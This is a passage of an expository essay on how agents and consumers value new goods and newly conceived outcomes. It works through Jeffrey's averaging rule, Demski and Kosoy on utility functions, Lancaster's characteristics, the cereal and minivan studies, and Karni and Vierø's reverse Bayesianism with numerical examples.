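They describe a researcher, Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal. She cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. But she may still hope that Alice handles the paper rather than Bob, because acceptance is more likely with Alice. Alice handling the paper corresponds to the handshake, and acceptance corresponds to trust.

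Samet and Schmeidler use this structure to find out what an agent ultimately cares about. If acceptance is a consequence, learning more about how it came about makes no difference, so "accepted, and Alice handled it" is as desirable as "accepted". "Alice handled it" fails this test because "Alice handled it, and the paper was accepted" is more desirable. An event that passes may be only part of a consequence, as "accepted, and Alice handled it" is, so they look for the largest events that pass. In the business meeting, trust passes and the firm handshake doesn't. Samet and Schmeidler note that an observer who uses Savage's theory has to guess the consequences in advance.

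The test works only with distinctions the agent can already make. If you have never considered whether your trust in somebody might be misplaced, your comparisons won't show that trust is worth more in some cases than in others.

Their model also shows why the numbers aren't unique. Suppose Eve thinks rejection, revision and acceptance equally likely and assigns them utilities of 0, ½ and 1. A second researcher gives them probabilities of ⅙, ⅓ and ½, and utilities of 0, ¾ and 1. The second researcher is more optimistic but has less to gain by moving from revision to acceptance, and these differences cancel out, so both researchers rank all events in the same way. For example, both are indifferent between learning that the journal wants a revision and learning that it has either accepted or rejected the paper outright. Both pieces of news are worth ½ to Eve and ¾ to the other researcher.

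An observer can tell the two researchers apart by looking at more than one act. In an earlier draft of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) assume that the agent has a desirability ranking for each of a large family of acts. They also assume that these rankings agree about which events are negligible, about likelihood, and about events on which two acts have the same results. Then only one probability function fits all the rankings, and utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The extra information is similar to what Savage obtained from preferences among acts.

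### When the agent conceives of a new distinction

Suppose you discover that some people take lessons in how to shake hands. You had never thought of dividing firm handshakes into natural and coached ones. If the old proposition "there is a firm handshake" keeps its probability and its desirability of 8, and you think a quarter of firm handshakes are coached, then the averaging rule requires

0.75 × des(natural) + 0.25 × des(coached) = 8.

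You might value both kinds at 8, or natural handshakes at 9 and coached ones at 5, or natural ones at 10 and coached ones at 2. If trust is still all that matters, no handshake can be worth more than 10, so a coached one must be worth at least 2. The old value limits the new ones but doesn't determine them. Each extra kind of handshake adds another unknown value, but there is still only one equation. You also have to make a new judgement about what share of handshakes are coached. If it were half, and a natural handshake were worth 10, a coached one would be worth 6.

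This constraint applies only if the old desirability stays the same, and the averaging rule doesn't determine whether it should. Suppose the agent now divides trust into deserved and misplaced trust, thinks a fifth of all trust is misplaced, and gives misplaced trust a value of −10. If trust in general is still worth 10, deserved trust must be worth 15, since 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−10) = 10. But the averaging rule also allows the agent to decide that the old 10 was really the value of deserved trust. Trust in general then falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If the share of misplaced trust is the same with and without a firm handshake, the desirability of the handshake falls from 8 to 4.8.

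Bolker's endless splitting provides for infinitely many distinctions, but not for every distinction an agent might discover. An agent could divide an evening's music by the minute at which it starts, then by the second, and so on forever, without ever distinguishing live music from recorded music. Bolker's theorem applies to a fixed set of propositions, and it doesn't cover the move to a larger set when an agent conceives of something new.

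The hunter-gatherer similarly can't assign a desirability to "my granddaughter studies category theory", because he can't formulate the proposition. But he can evaluate "my granddaughter spends her days on something I wouldn't understand", which covers that case and many others. If he later learns what category theory is and keeps his view of the broader proposition, the averaging rule connects the new value to the old one, but very loosely, because category theory would be only a tiny part of what that proposition covers.

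### Agents that evaluate only events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) defends Jeffrey's approach for agents in general, including artificial ones. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function.

On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, its utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Any moral facts the agent is unsure of must also be derivable from the physical description. Demski prefers to start from what an agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have the same standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The agent doesn't need to assign a value to any complete world, and there may be no complete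 worlds, since it might always be possible to add more detail. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, but much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

His argument about computability uses an agent with a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes utility from the string can look for the 1. But if the string contains only zeros, the program never finishes, because a 1 might always come later. So no program can compute this simple utility function for every history.

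An agent that evaluates propositions needs only a probability p that it will ever press the button. Its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second day, and so on, halving each day. Before the first day, p is ½ and the expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, p is ⅓ and the expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, p is ⅕ and the expected utility is −6. Each update is easy to compute. Demski adds that this agent would press the button at once, and that he doesn't claim to have solved the paradox about procrastination.

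Demski would ultimately replace Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It requires only that the agent's expectations not be too easy to exploit through bets. In the simple button case, such an agent presses the button if it has any doubt that it would do so later. But if waiting brought some benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it would eventually stop delaying. He regards this as a problem for anyone who builds such a system.

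In a review of Demski's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility functions over physical worlds face a real problem, because an agent whose understanding of physics changes would have to redefine its utility function on a new set of worlds. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also denies that the problem requires giving up utility functions. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and changes how the agent calculates expectations, though she acknowledges caveats.

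Kosoy doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and she gives an example in which evaluating propositions is no easier. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n exactly when the program stops after n steps. Running the program shows what happens each day. But the probability p that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops. No program can calculate this number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary precision, so the expected utility 20p − 10 is incomputable too. Demski's agent could make its calculation because its probabilities followed a convenient pattern.

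In a later comment, Demski wrote that he had combined three separate points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". The three points are that beliefs can be about events without any underlying worlds, that utilities can attach to events in the same way, and that an incomputable utility function seems less strange if the agent only ever works with expectations. Kosoy's random program counts against only the third. Her objection about language matters more for the hunter-gatherer, because he can't apply the averaging rule to category theory until he has acquired the concept.

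## Valuing a new good by characteristics already valued

People can judge many new things, like the forager's unknown fruit, by features they already value, though the hunter-gatherer can't evaluate category theory until he has the concept. The economist Kelvin Lancaster based a theory of demand on this idea in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966). In his theory, shoppers value goods only for their characteristics, properties such as sweetness or warmth that different goods have in different amounts.

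### A new good as a new column

Write x for the quantities of the goods a shopper buys and z for the amounts of the characteristics those goods yield. If every unit of a good always yields the same characteristics, then

z = Bx,

where B is a table with a row for each characteristic and a column for each good. Utility is a function of z, so goods affect it only through their characteristics.

Suppose a shopper cares about flavour and fibre in breakfast cereal, and has the utility function u = √(z₁z₂), where z₁ is the amount of flavour and z₂ the amount of fibre. At first the shops sell only flakes and bran, but later they add a third cereal.

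| | Flakes | Bran | New cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour per packet | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fibre per packet | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Every packet costs £1 and the shopper has £10. Any ten packets of flakes and bran yield 50 units of flavour and fibre in total, and the product z₁z₂ is largest when the two amounts are equal. The shopper therefore buys five packets of each, which yield 25 units of flavour and 25 of fibre, giving u = √(25 × 25) = 25.

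The new cereal adds a column to B and leaves the utility function unchanged. Ten packets yield 30 units of each characteristic, so u rises to 30. Swapping one packet for flakes would change the amounts to 31 and 28 and lower their product from 900 to 868, so the shopper buys only the new cereal.

Before the new cereal arrived, the shopper could have reached a utility of 30 with £12, by buying six packets of flakes and six of bran. The new cereal is therefore worth as much to this shopper as an extra £2. The most the shopper would pay for it is £1.20 a packet. At that price, £10 buys 8⅓ packets, which yield 25 units of each characteristic, the same as £10 spent on the old cereals. At any higher price, the shopper would do better with flakes and bran.

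Sometimes we can predict a choice without knowing the buyer's utility function. If the new cereal had 2 units of each characteristic, nobody who wanted more of both would buy it at £1, because half a packet of flakes and half a packet of bran yield 2.5 units of each for the same money. If it had 3 units of each, the choice would depend on the buyer's preferences, and someone who cares only about flavour would go on buying flakes.

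Characteristics can interact in this theory. With u = √(z₁z₂), extra flavour is worth more to someone who already has plenty of fibre. But under z = Bx, one good can't change what another yields, so the equation doesn't fit a pickle that spoils the taste of ice cream, or the commuter's car, which yields no journeys without petrol. Lancaster's fuller version allows for such cases by having people combine goods in activities, such as driving to work, which then yield the characteristics.

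### What the old goods leave open

Now suppose that each packet of the new cereal also makes the eater more alert, which no breakfast has done before. If z₃ is the amount of alertness, the shopper needs a function v(z₁, z₂, z₃). Keeping the old values requires only that

v(z₁, z₂, 0) = √(z₁z₂).

Both √(z₁z₂) + z₃ and √(z₁z₂) − z₃ satisfy this condition. If each packet yields one unit of alertness, ten packets are worth 40 on the first function and 20 on the second. Flakes and bran are worth 25 on both, so a shopper with the first function switches to the new cereal, while one with the second keeps buying flakes and bran. Their earlier purchases could not have shown this difference, because z₃ was always zero.

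A good with only familiar characteristics can cause the same trouble if it has them in unfamiliar proportions. In any diet of flakes and bran, the ratio of flavour to fibre is between 1/4 and 4. The shopper's choices reveal a ranking of diets within that range. If someone invents a cereal that is all flavour, the formula √(z₁z₂) assigns zero to a diet of only that cereal. Another formula could give the same values as √(z₁z₂) everywhere within the range but assign that diet a high value.

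Recorded music was hard to value when it was new because concerts had always supplied music and company together. A new cereal with 3 units of each characteristic was easier to value because a mixture of existing cereals had the same proportions.

### The price at which nobody would buy

Economists can also value a new good without describing its characteristics. They keep the quantities of goods in the utility function and assume that the new good was always there, in a quantity of zero until it was introduced. In 1940, John Hicks applied this idea to measuring national income, and Erwin Rothbarth worked out the mathematics a year later in a paper on rationing. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) explains their approach and applies it to breakfast cereal.

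If a good's price is so high that someone buys none of it, they are in the same position as if it were not yet sold. The lowest price at which they buy none is the good's reservation price, or virtual price. We can therefore treat the arrival of a new good as a fall in its price from the reservation price to the market price, and measure the benefit as we would for any other price cut.

For example, suppose someone buys ten boxes of a new tea each year at £3 a box. They would buy five at £4.50 and none at £6, and demand falls in a straight line between these points. The first box is worth almost £6 to them and the last only £3, so on average a box is worth £1.50 more than it costs. The yearly gain is

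½ × (£6 − £3) × 10 = £15.

This is the consumer surplus, the area between the demand curve and the price. It is only approximately right, because a price rise also leaves the buyer poorer, which can affect demand. For an exact figure, Hausman calculates how much income the buyer would need at the reservation price to be as well off as they are with the new good. Dividing this by their actual income gives a cost-of-living index. For the shopper with flakes and bran, the index is 12/10, so being equally well off without the new cereal costs 20 per cent more.

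Economists infer a new good's value from what people buy once it is on sale, and then assume that people had the same utility function before. Assuming that the good was always in the function doesn't determine its value, just as defining a function over all possible worlds didn't determine the value of category theory.

### A new breakfast cereal

Cereal makers introduced about 190 brands in the United States between 1980 and 1992, adding to about 160 already on sale. More than half of the new brands had disappeared by the time Hausman wrote. He studied Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The company already sold ordinary Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios, so one might expect a third kind to be worth little to anyone.

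His data came from supermarket tills in seven American metropolitan areas and covered 137 weeks from January 1990. He estimated how households divide their spending first between cereal and everything else, then among cereals for adults, children and families, and finally among brands. Within the family group, he estimated from the data how readily buyers switch from any one brand to any other.

Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios sold for an average of $3.48 a pound. Hausman's best estimate of the reservation price was $7.14 (with a standard error of $1.33), about twice as much. He used the demand curve to calculate a consumer surplus of $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents for each person in the country.

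Nobody had ever charged $7.14, so the estimate depends on extending the demand curve beyond the observed prices. As a check, Hausman drew a straight line that touched the curve at the average price and followed it up to the price at which sales would be zero. If the true curve bends away from this line towards higher prices, as he assumed, the line gives a lower limit for that price. The limit was between $5.55 and $5.94, which still leaves a considerable surplus.

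He then made a rough calculation for the whole industry. About a quarter of the cereal Americans ate came from brands less than ten years old. If the reservation price of each had been about twice its actual price, the official price index for cereal would be about 25 per cent too high, because it ignored the benefit of new brands. This is a large extrapolation from a single brand, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which was unusually successful.

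Hausman rejected the use of characteristics for products like this. He couldn't see how to describe Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by its attributes, except perhaps by the amounts of apple and cinnamon. When he tried to explain choices among French champagnes, bubble content was never statistically significant. He thought the best measure of similarity between two products was how many buyers switch from one to the other when a price changes. That measure requires both products to be on sale already. Lancaster's method can value a product before its launch, but only if someone can write down its column of characteristics.

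In a comment published with Hausman's study, Timothy Bresnahan praised the flexible treatment of brands but doubted the estimated demand curve. When a brand becomes more popular, its price and sales may rise together, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this bias, Hausman used prices in other cities. If the price of Cheerios rose in Boston and Chicago at the same time, he attributed both increases to a change in costs, and he used such changes to estimate how buyers respond to price.

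But a national advertising campaign can also raise demand, and therefore prices, in Boston and Chicago at once. Hausman's method would treat such a price rise as an increase in costs. Because the advertising would keep sales up, buyers would seem loyal to the brand. The estimated demand curve would be too steep, and the estimates of the reservation price and consumer surplus would be too high. Bresnahan conceded that the method would work if there were no national changes in demand, or if shops didn't foresee them when setting prices, but he found neither assumption convincing. His objection looks strong for an industry in which, by Hausman's own account, launching a brand takes $20–40 million of advertising and promotion in the first year.

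They also disagreed about competition. Hausman argued that a third kind of Cheerios lets General Mills charge more for the other two, since some of the customers driven away by the higher prices will buy the new kind. He estimated price rises of about 1 cent for ordinary Cheerios and 8 cents for Honey-Nut Cheerios, which reduce the yearly gain to $66.8 million. Bresnahan replied that this calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, although rivals usually cut their prices when a new product appears. The old brands also lose customers to the new one, which gives General Mills less to gain from raising their prices, so those prices could rise or fall.

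### The minivan

Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, combined characteristics with data on sales to value the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984. In models of this type, the utility that person i gets from vehicle j is roughly

uᵢⱼ = (common value of j) + (i's own tastes for j's characteristics) + εᵢⱼ.

The common value depends on price, size, acceleration and other characteristics. The second term lets some people care more than others about a characteristic such as size. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is person i's random taste for vehicle j, unrelated to that person's random taste for any other vehicle. Researchers add it because people in the same circumstances often buy different cars.

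This random term can make any new product seem valuable. Each new vehicle gives every buyer another independent draw, and buyers choose the vehicle with the highest total. Suppose that J vehicles are identical apart from ε, and that ε follows the distribution used in the standard logit model. The average utility of a buyer's best choice is then a constant plus ln J. Adding a second identical vehicle raises this average by ln 2, or about 0.69. With a hundred vehicles the gain over one is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as more are added. The researcher converts these gains into money by dividing by the utility of a dollar, so they are even larger in a model that makes buyers seem insensitive to price.

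Petrin compared four models of the same market. The table gives the average gain, in 1982–84 dollars, for people who bought a minivan in 1984. The gain is the compensation they would need if nobody sold minivans. The last two columns divide it between the listed characteristics and the random term.

| Model | Gain per buyer | From characteristics | From the random term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
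| Logit with correction for price | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| With personal tastes for characteristics | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| With data on buyers as well | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

According to the simple logit model, minivan buyers greatly disliked the characteristics of minivans compared with those of their next choice, but bought them because of very large random tastes. The model implies that they were willing to pay $22,374 on average for a vehicle that cost less than $9,000. Petrin points out that Chrysler would hardly have charged so little if that were true.

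The price correction accounts for qualities that buyers can see but that are missing from the data. Better cars tend to cost more, so without the correction people seem not to mind high prices. The correction nearly doubled the estimated sensitivity to price and nearly halved the estimated gain. Letting tastes for characteristics differ between people reduced the gain again, because people in the model who like roomy cars could then switch to other roomy cars if they couldn't have a minivan.

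For the last model, Petrin used a government survey of household spending. Minivan buyers had an average family size of 3.86, compared with 2.87 for all buyers of new vehicles. He required the model to reproduce the figure for minivan buyers and several others, including how often people with different incomes buy new cars. The random term then contributed only $396, but that is still almost a third of the gain, so even the best of the four estimates depends noticeably on it.

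Petrin also calculated what every manufacturer would have charged if there had been no minivans, which answers one of Bresnahan's complaints about the cereal study. By his estimate, the minivan lowered the price of General Motors' Chevrolet Celebrity station wagon by $127 and raised that of Chrysler's LeBaron wagon by $297. Rivals cut their prices, as Bresnahan would expect, while the innovator charged more for a close substitute, as Hausman would expect. Overall, people who bought other vehicles received about 43 per cent of the $367 million that consumers gained in 1984. Over the first five years, consumers gained $2.8 billion, but the industry's profits rose by only about $0.1 billion because most of what Chrysler earned came at the expense of other manufacturers.

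### Valuing a good after people have bought it

A study based on Petrin's list of characteristics could not have predicted the minivan's value in 1983, because the list includes being a minivan and no earlier vehicle was one. Sales of older vehicles could help show what size, acceleration, fuel economy and air conditioning were worth, but only sales of minivans could show what being a minivan was worth. In Lancaster's terms, the minivan added a row to B for the new characteristic as well as a column for the new good.

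Ford had considered a similar vehicle, the Mini/Max, in the early 1970s. Its managers gave the idea little support because they feared losing sales of station wagons. Station wagon sales in the United States did fall, from 950,000 to 300,000 in the seven years after 1984. But Chrysler sold 170,000 minivans in the first year, and by the end of 1987 the minivans had earned an estimated profit of almost $1.5 billion, about twice the reported cost of development.

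Clark and Gong (2021) observe in *Why Do Some New Products Fail* that researchers also tend to study products that succeeded. They apply the same kind of model to Vanilla Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced and later withdrew. Someone deciding whether to try a new product can't assume it will resemble Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios or the minivan, because people kept buying those.

The cereal and minivan studies both value a good after people have bought it, which suits their purpose of measuring how much consumers gained. They are less useful to a new good's first customer. Before the phonograph went on sale, for example, there were no purchases from which to calculate a listener's reservation price.

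### Stable tastes and changing skills

Consumer surplus calculations assume that each buyer's utility function was the same before and after the new good arrived. If the advertising for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios changed what people wanted, a demand curve from the 1990s may not describe the shoppers of 1988. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend the much stronger assumption that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. They propose that economists explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

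Their theory resembles Lancaster's, but households take a more active part. People care about basic "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, which nobody can buy directly. They produce these from market goods, their own time, their skills and other inputs. In symbols,

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

A new good may change how people produce a commodity without changing their utility function U. The phonograph, for example, lets people produce music appreciation at home.

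The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same but he becomes better at appreciating music. Suppose appreciation equals hours of listening multiplied by skill, and an hour of the listener's time is worth £10. With a skill of 1, a unit of appreciation costs £10. Once listening has raised his skill to 2, a unit costs £5, so he wants more appreciation.

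More appreciation doesn't necessarily mean more listening. Say the listener started with 4 units of appreciation a week, which took 4 hours, and experience then halves the time each unit takes. If appreciation rises to 12 units in response, listening time rises to 6 hours. If appreciation rises only to 6 units, listening time falls to 3 hours. Hours of listening therefore grow with experience only if demand for appreciation is sufficiently sensitive to the time each unit takes.

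Listening also builds skill for the future, which makes it cheaper than it looks. Stigler and Becker write the cost of one more unit of appreciation as

w / MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and A is the value of the time that the added skill will save later. If A is £3 for the listener with a skill of 1, the first unit really costs £7. Older people have fewer years in which to use the skill, so A shrinks towards zero and they have less reason to invest in it.

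Heroin has the opposite effect, because the user wants euphoria and past euphoria makes each dose less effective. If a dose at first yields 1 unit of euphoria and later only half a unit, the cost of euphoria doubles. A user who cuts back from 4 units of euphoria to 3 now needs 6 doses instead of 4, so heroin use rises while euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted because their demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, which reverses the usual explanation.

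The same account can explain how people learn to like a new product, but it can also explain almost anything else. If skill rises from 1 to 2, a utility function U(t, Z) over hours of listening t and other commodities Z becomes U(2t, Z). An observer who sees only hours and spending can say either that the listener's skill has doubled or that the listener's taste for listening has changed. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Whenever behaviour changes, one can add an unobserved skill to the function and say that tastes stayed the same. Dietrich and List's theorem similarly turns any explanation in which the salient properties change into one in which they stay fixed.

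Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The music example does fairly well by that standard because it makes observable predictions. Education should increase the effect of exposure to music, and time spent on music should be more likely to fall in old age. A researcher would also have to measure musical skill separately, for example by testing what listeners can hear, because otherwise "skill" is only another name for the change in behaviour. The researcher could then check whether listeners' skill rises before their consumption does.

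New information can also change people's preferences without changing their tastes. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) examines the hypothesis that tastes are fixed. In one of the models it describes, fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed, and all changes of preference come from what the agent learns. A forager who starts picking a fruit after hearing that it is sweet fits this model. A later section considers experiences that seem to change the tastes themselves.

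For Stigler and Becker, a hunter-gatherer and a mathematician could have the same utility function. Both might want understanding and other people's respect, but an hour with a book on category theory would produce plenty of each for the mathematician and almost none for the hunter-gatherer, who lacks the training. This agrees with the commenter who thought that mathematicians enjoy puzzles and status much as anybody does. But it explains the mathematician's interest only if we have independent reason to think the hunter-gatherer already valued this abstract kind of understanding. If we add it to his list of basic commodities because his descendants took up mathematics, we have assumed that he and they have the same tastes.

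## Adding a newly discovered outcome while old values stay fixed

If the hunter-gatherer never valued abstract understanding, his utility function needs a new entry before it can cover category theory. Lancaster thought the traditional theory of demand could not handle such cases, because a new good requires replacing the old utility function with a completely new one. Even complete knowledge of someone's preferences among the old goods gives no information about the new function. He called a theory that can make no use of such information "a remarkably empty one". Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote this complaint and reply that when people choose under uncertainty, their attitude to risk and their beliefs about the relative likelihood of the old possibilities can stay the same after a discovery.

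The reply relies on a theory of awareness growth. A person's awareness grows when they conceive of acts, outcomes or distinctions for the first time. Karni and Vierø set out this theory in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) and published the final version in 2013.

### Why Bayesian updating only removes possibilities

Bayes' rule is the standard account of learning. Suppose a hunter thinks the herd is by the river with probability 0.5, on the plain with probability 0.3 and in the hills with probability 0.2. A scout reports that the plain is empty. The hunter rules out the plain and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 0.71 for the river and 0.29 for the hills. The river is still two and a half times as likely as the hills.

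Each such step shortens the list of possibilities. If the hunter had given the marsh a probability of zero, no report could raise it, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. If he had never thought of the marsh at all, he would have no probability to update. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could weigh sinking, turning back, losing some of his ships or reaching India, but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent.

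### States built from acts and outcomes

Savage took the set of states as given, so his theory has no way to enlarge it. Karni and Vierø construct the states from the available acts and their possible outcomes, with each state specifying one outcome for every act.

Suppose a patient can take medicine A or medicine B, and either may cure her or fail. There are then four states. Doctors now discover an outcome that nobody had thought of, the loss of the sense of smell. Each medicine has three possible outcomes, so there are nine states, and the old four are among them:

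| | B cures | B fails | B destroys smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cures | old | old | new |
| A fails | old | old | new |
| A destroys smell | new | new | new |

In general, m acts and n outcomes give nᵐ conceivable states. The patient may consider some of them impossible. If she is sure that A always cures, only the top row has nonzero probability.

Discovering a new act changes the states in another way. If a third medicine becomes available before anyone has heard of the loss of smell, each of the four original states splits into two, one where the third medicine would cure and one where it would fail. This makes eight states, but the outcomes stay the same, so the agent's utility function doesn't need a new number.

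Sometimes people know both the act and the outcome but believe that one can't lead to the other. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the link between them. Once the link was discovered, people could assign positive probability to states that had seemed impossible.

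Karni and Vierø count sound recording as a new act, along with nuclear chain reactions and option trading. But for a listener who also cares about the players' company, recording also brings a new outcome.

### What the axioms keep fixed

In Karni and Vierø's model, an agent ranks bets at each level of awareness. A bet assigns a lottery over known outcomes to each state, and each ranking satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility. A discovery enlarges the set of bets, so the agent has one ranking before the discovery and another after it. Two further axioms connect these rankings.

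The axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to rank lotteries that have only old outcomes as prizes just as it did before the discovery. For example, if the patient was indifferent between partial relief and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of a cure and a 25 per cent chance of failure, she must still be indifferent after hearing about the loss of smell.

Awareness consistency covers bets whose payoffs depend on the state. If two bets pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as it ranked the corresponding bets before the discovery.

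Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, its new utility function extends the old one, and the old states keep their relative probabilities. The new function extends the old one if, once both use the same zero and unit, it gives every old outcome the same number as before and adds numbers for the new outcomes.

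The earlier example of the patient who is sure that A cures shows where the rule for probabilities comes from. She thinks B would cure her with probability 0.6 and fail with probability 0.4. She is offered two tickets for a prize with utility 1, where getting nothing has utility 0. The first ticket wins if B fails, so its expected utility is 0.4. The second gives a two-thirds chance of the prize if B cures, so its expected utility is ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4, and she is indifferent between the two tickets.

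Now she learns that B may destroy her sense of smell, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. Neither ticket pays anything in that case, so by awareness consistency she must still be indifferent between them. The probability that B fails is therefore still two thirds of the probability that B cures. The two probabilities must add up to 0.8, so the probability that B fails is 0.32 and the probability that it cures is 0.48.

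Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism. When an agent rules out some states, Bayes' rule moves their probability to the remaining states, in proportion to the probabilities those states already have. Reverse Bayesianism instead moves probability from the old states to newly discovered ones, taking from each old state in proportion to its probability. If the patient later learned that B can't affect her sense of smell, Bayes' rule would restore the original probabilities, 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.

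Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, credit Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid with showing that the axiom of invariant risk preferences is redundant. If two bets differ only in one old state, where the first pays lottery p and the second pays lottery q, an expected utility maximizer who thinks that state possible prefers the bet with the better lottery. So if the ranking of the bets has to stay the same after a discovery, the ranking of p and q does too.

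An agent that satisfies awareness consistency therefore can't revise the utilities of old outcomes. The theorem doesn't justify keeping these utilities fixed, because its axioms assume that they stay fixed. The next section covers discoveries that put this assumption in doubt.

### Finding the number for the new outcome

The theorem places no restriction on the utility of the new outcome. A patient who assigns 1 to a cure and 0 to a failed treatment might assign −4 to losing her sense of smell, or 0.5 if she works in a sewer. Both utility functions extend the old one. To find out which is hers, someone has to ask her a new question, which can be done using lotteries.

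Suppose the hunter-gatherer values an evening with a feast at 1 and an ordinary evening at 0. A mathematician visits and teaches him until he can conceive of spending an evening on category theory. She then offers him a choice between a feast for certain and a lottery that gives him an evening of category theory with some probability and an ordinary evening otherwise. If he is indifferent when the probability is 25 per cent, then

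1 = 0.25 × u(category theory) + 0.75 × 0,

so category theory is worth 4 to him.

This choice of lottery works only if he likes category theory at least as much as a feast. If he ranks it between a feast and an ordinary evening, category theory has to be the sure option, as book B was for Alice. If he finds it worse than an ordinary evening, the ordinary evening has to be the sure option. Suppose an ordinary evening is as good to him as a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of category theory and an 80 per cent chance of a feast. Then 0 = 0.2 × u(category theory) + 0.8 × 1, so category theory is worth −4.

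A single point of indifference is enough to set the new outcome's utility because the old utilities already fix the scale. If category theory has a utility of 4, the hunter-gatherer must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of it, with an expected utility of 1.2, to a feast for certain. But the 4 applies to a whole evening of one kind, so an evening that combines category theory with a feast is another new outcome. The number of such combinations can grow quickly, as an earlier section showed.

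After only a few lessons, his answer may also be a guess about what he will come to enjoy. Perhaps he thinks he is equally likely to love the subject, making such an evening worth 8, or to find it no better than an ordinary evening, worth 0. The 4 is then an average, and he will replace it with 8 or 0 once he finds out, without any change in his tastes.

This partly answers the question in the forum thread. When the hunter-gatherer discovers category theory, he can keep his old rankings, but he still has to rank the new outcome against the old ones.

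### What a new outcome does to ordinary choices

Because the new outcome's utility can take any value, the theory makes few predictions about choices between real acts. The patient originally preferred A, worth 1, to B, worth 0.6. With the loss of smell at −4, B is worth 0.48 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.32, and she still prefers A. If the unforeseen outcome had instead been a benefit worth 4, B would have been worth 0.48 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.28, and she would have switched to B. Both choices are consistent with the theory.

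Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, mention that Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi have criticized the theory on these grounds. An observer can test it only by offering bets on the old states, like the two tickets, and people rarely face such bets outside a laboratory. But these bets and lotteries over old outcomes are the right way to check whether the old values survived.

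The theory also leaves open how much probability the new states get. Karni and Vierø deny that this is a special weakness, because standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but a standard Bayesian agent has to set those probabilities only once, while Karni and Vierø's agent has to make a new judgement after every discovery.

Chakravarty and colleagues reduce the number of judgements by assuming that the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose that, before anyone has heard of the loss of smell, the patient discovers that A can fail, with probability 0.2. The two old states, in which A cures, drop from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32. Independence divides the remaining 0.2 in the same proportion, so the probability that A fails and B would cure is 0.12, and the probability that both fail is 0.08.

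Whether independence is reasonable depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible for groundwater contamination from fracking and explosions from imported liquefied gas. It is implausible for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. In such cases the agent must also judge how the outcomes are correlated.

### A value for "none of the above"

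The agent in this first model never expects a discovery and acts as if its current list of outcomes were complete, however often the list has turned out to be incomplete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; final version 2017) models an agent that can suspect there are outcomes it cannot describe.

They add one abstract outcome, x, which stands for "none of the above" and may cover one unknown outcome, many or none. In their main example, a doctor can prescribe an established medicine or a newly approved one. Each medicine may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody can yet describe, so there are again nine states. Four are fully describable, and in the other five at least one medicine leads to x.

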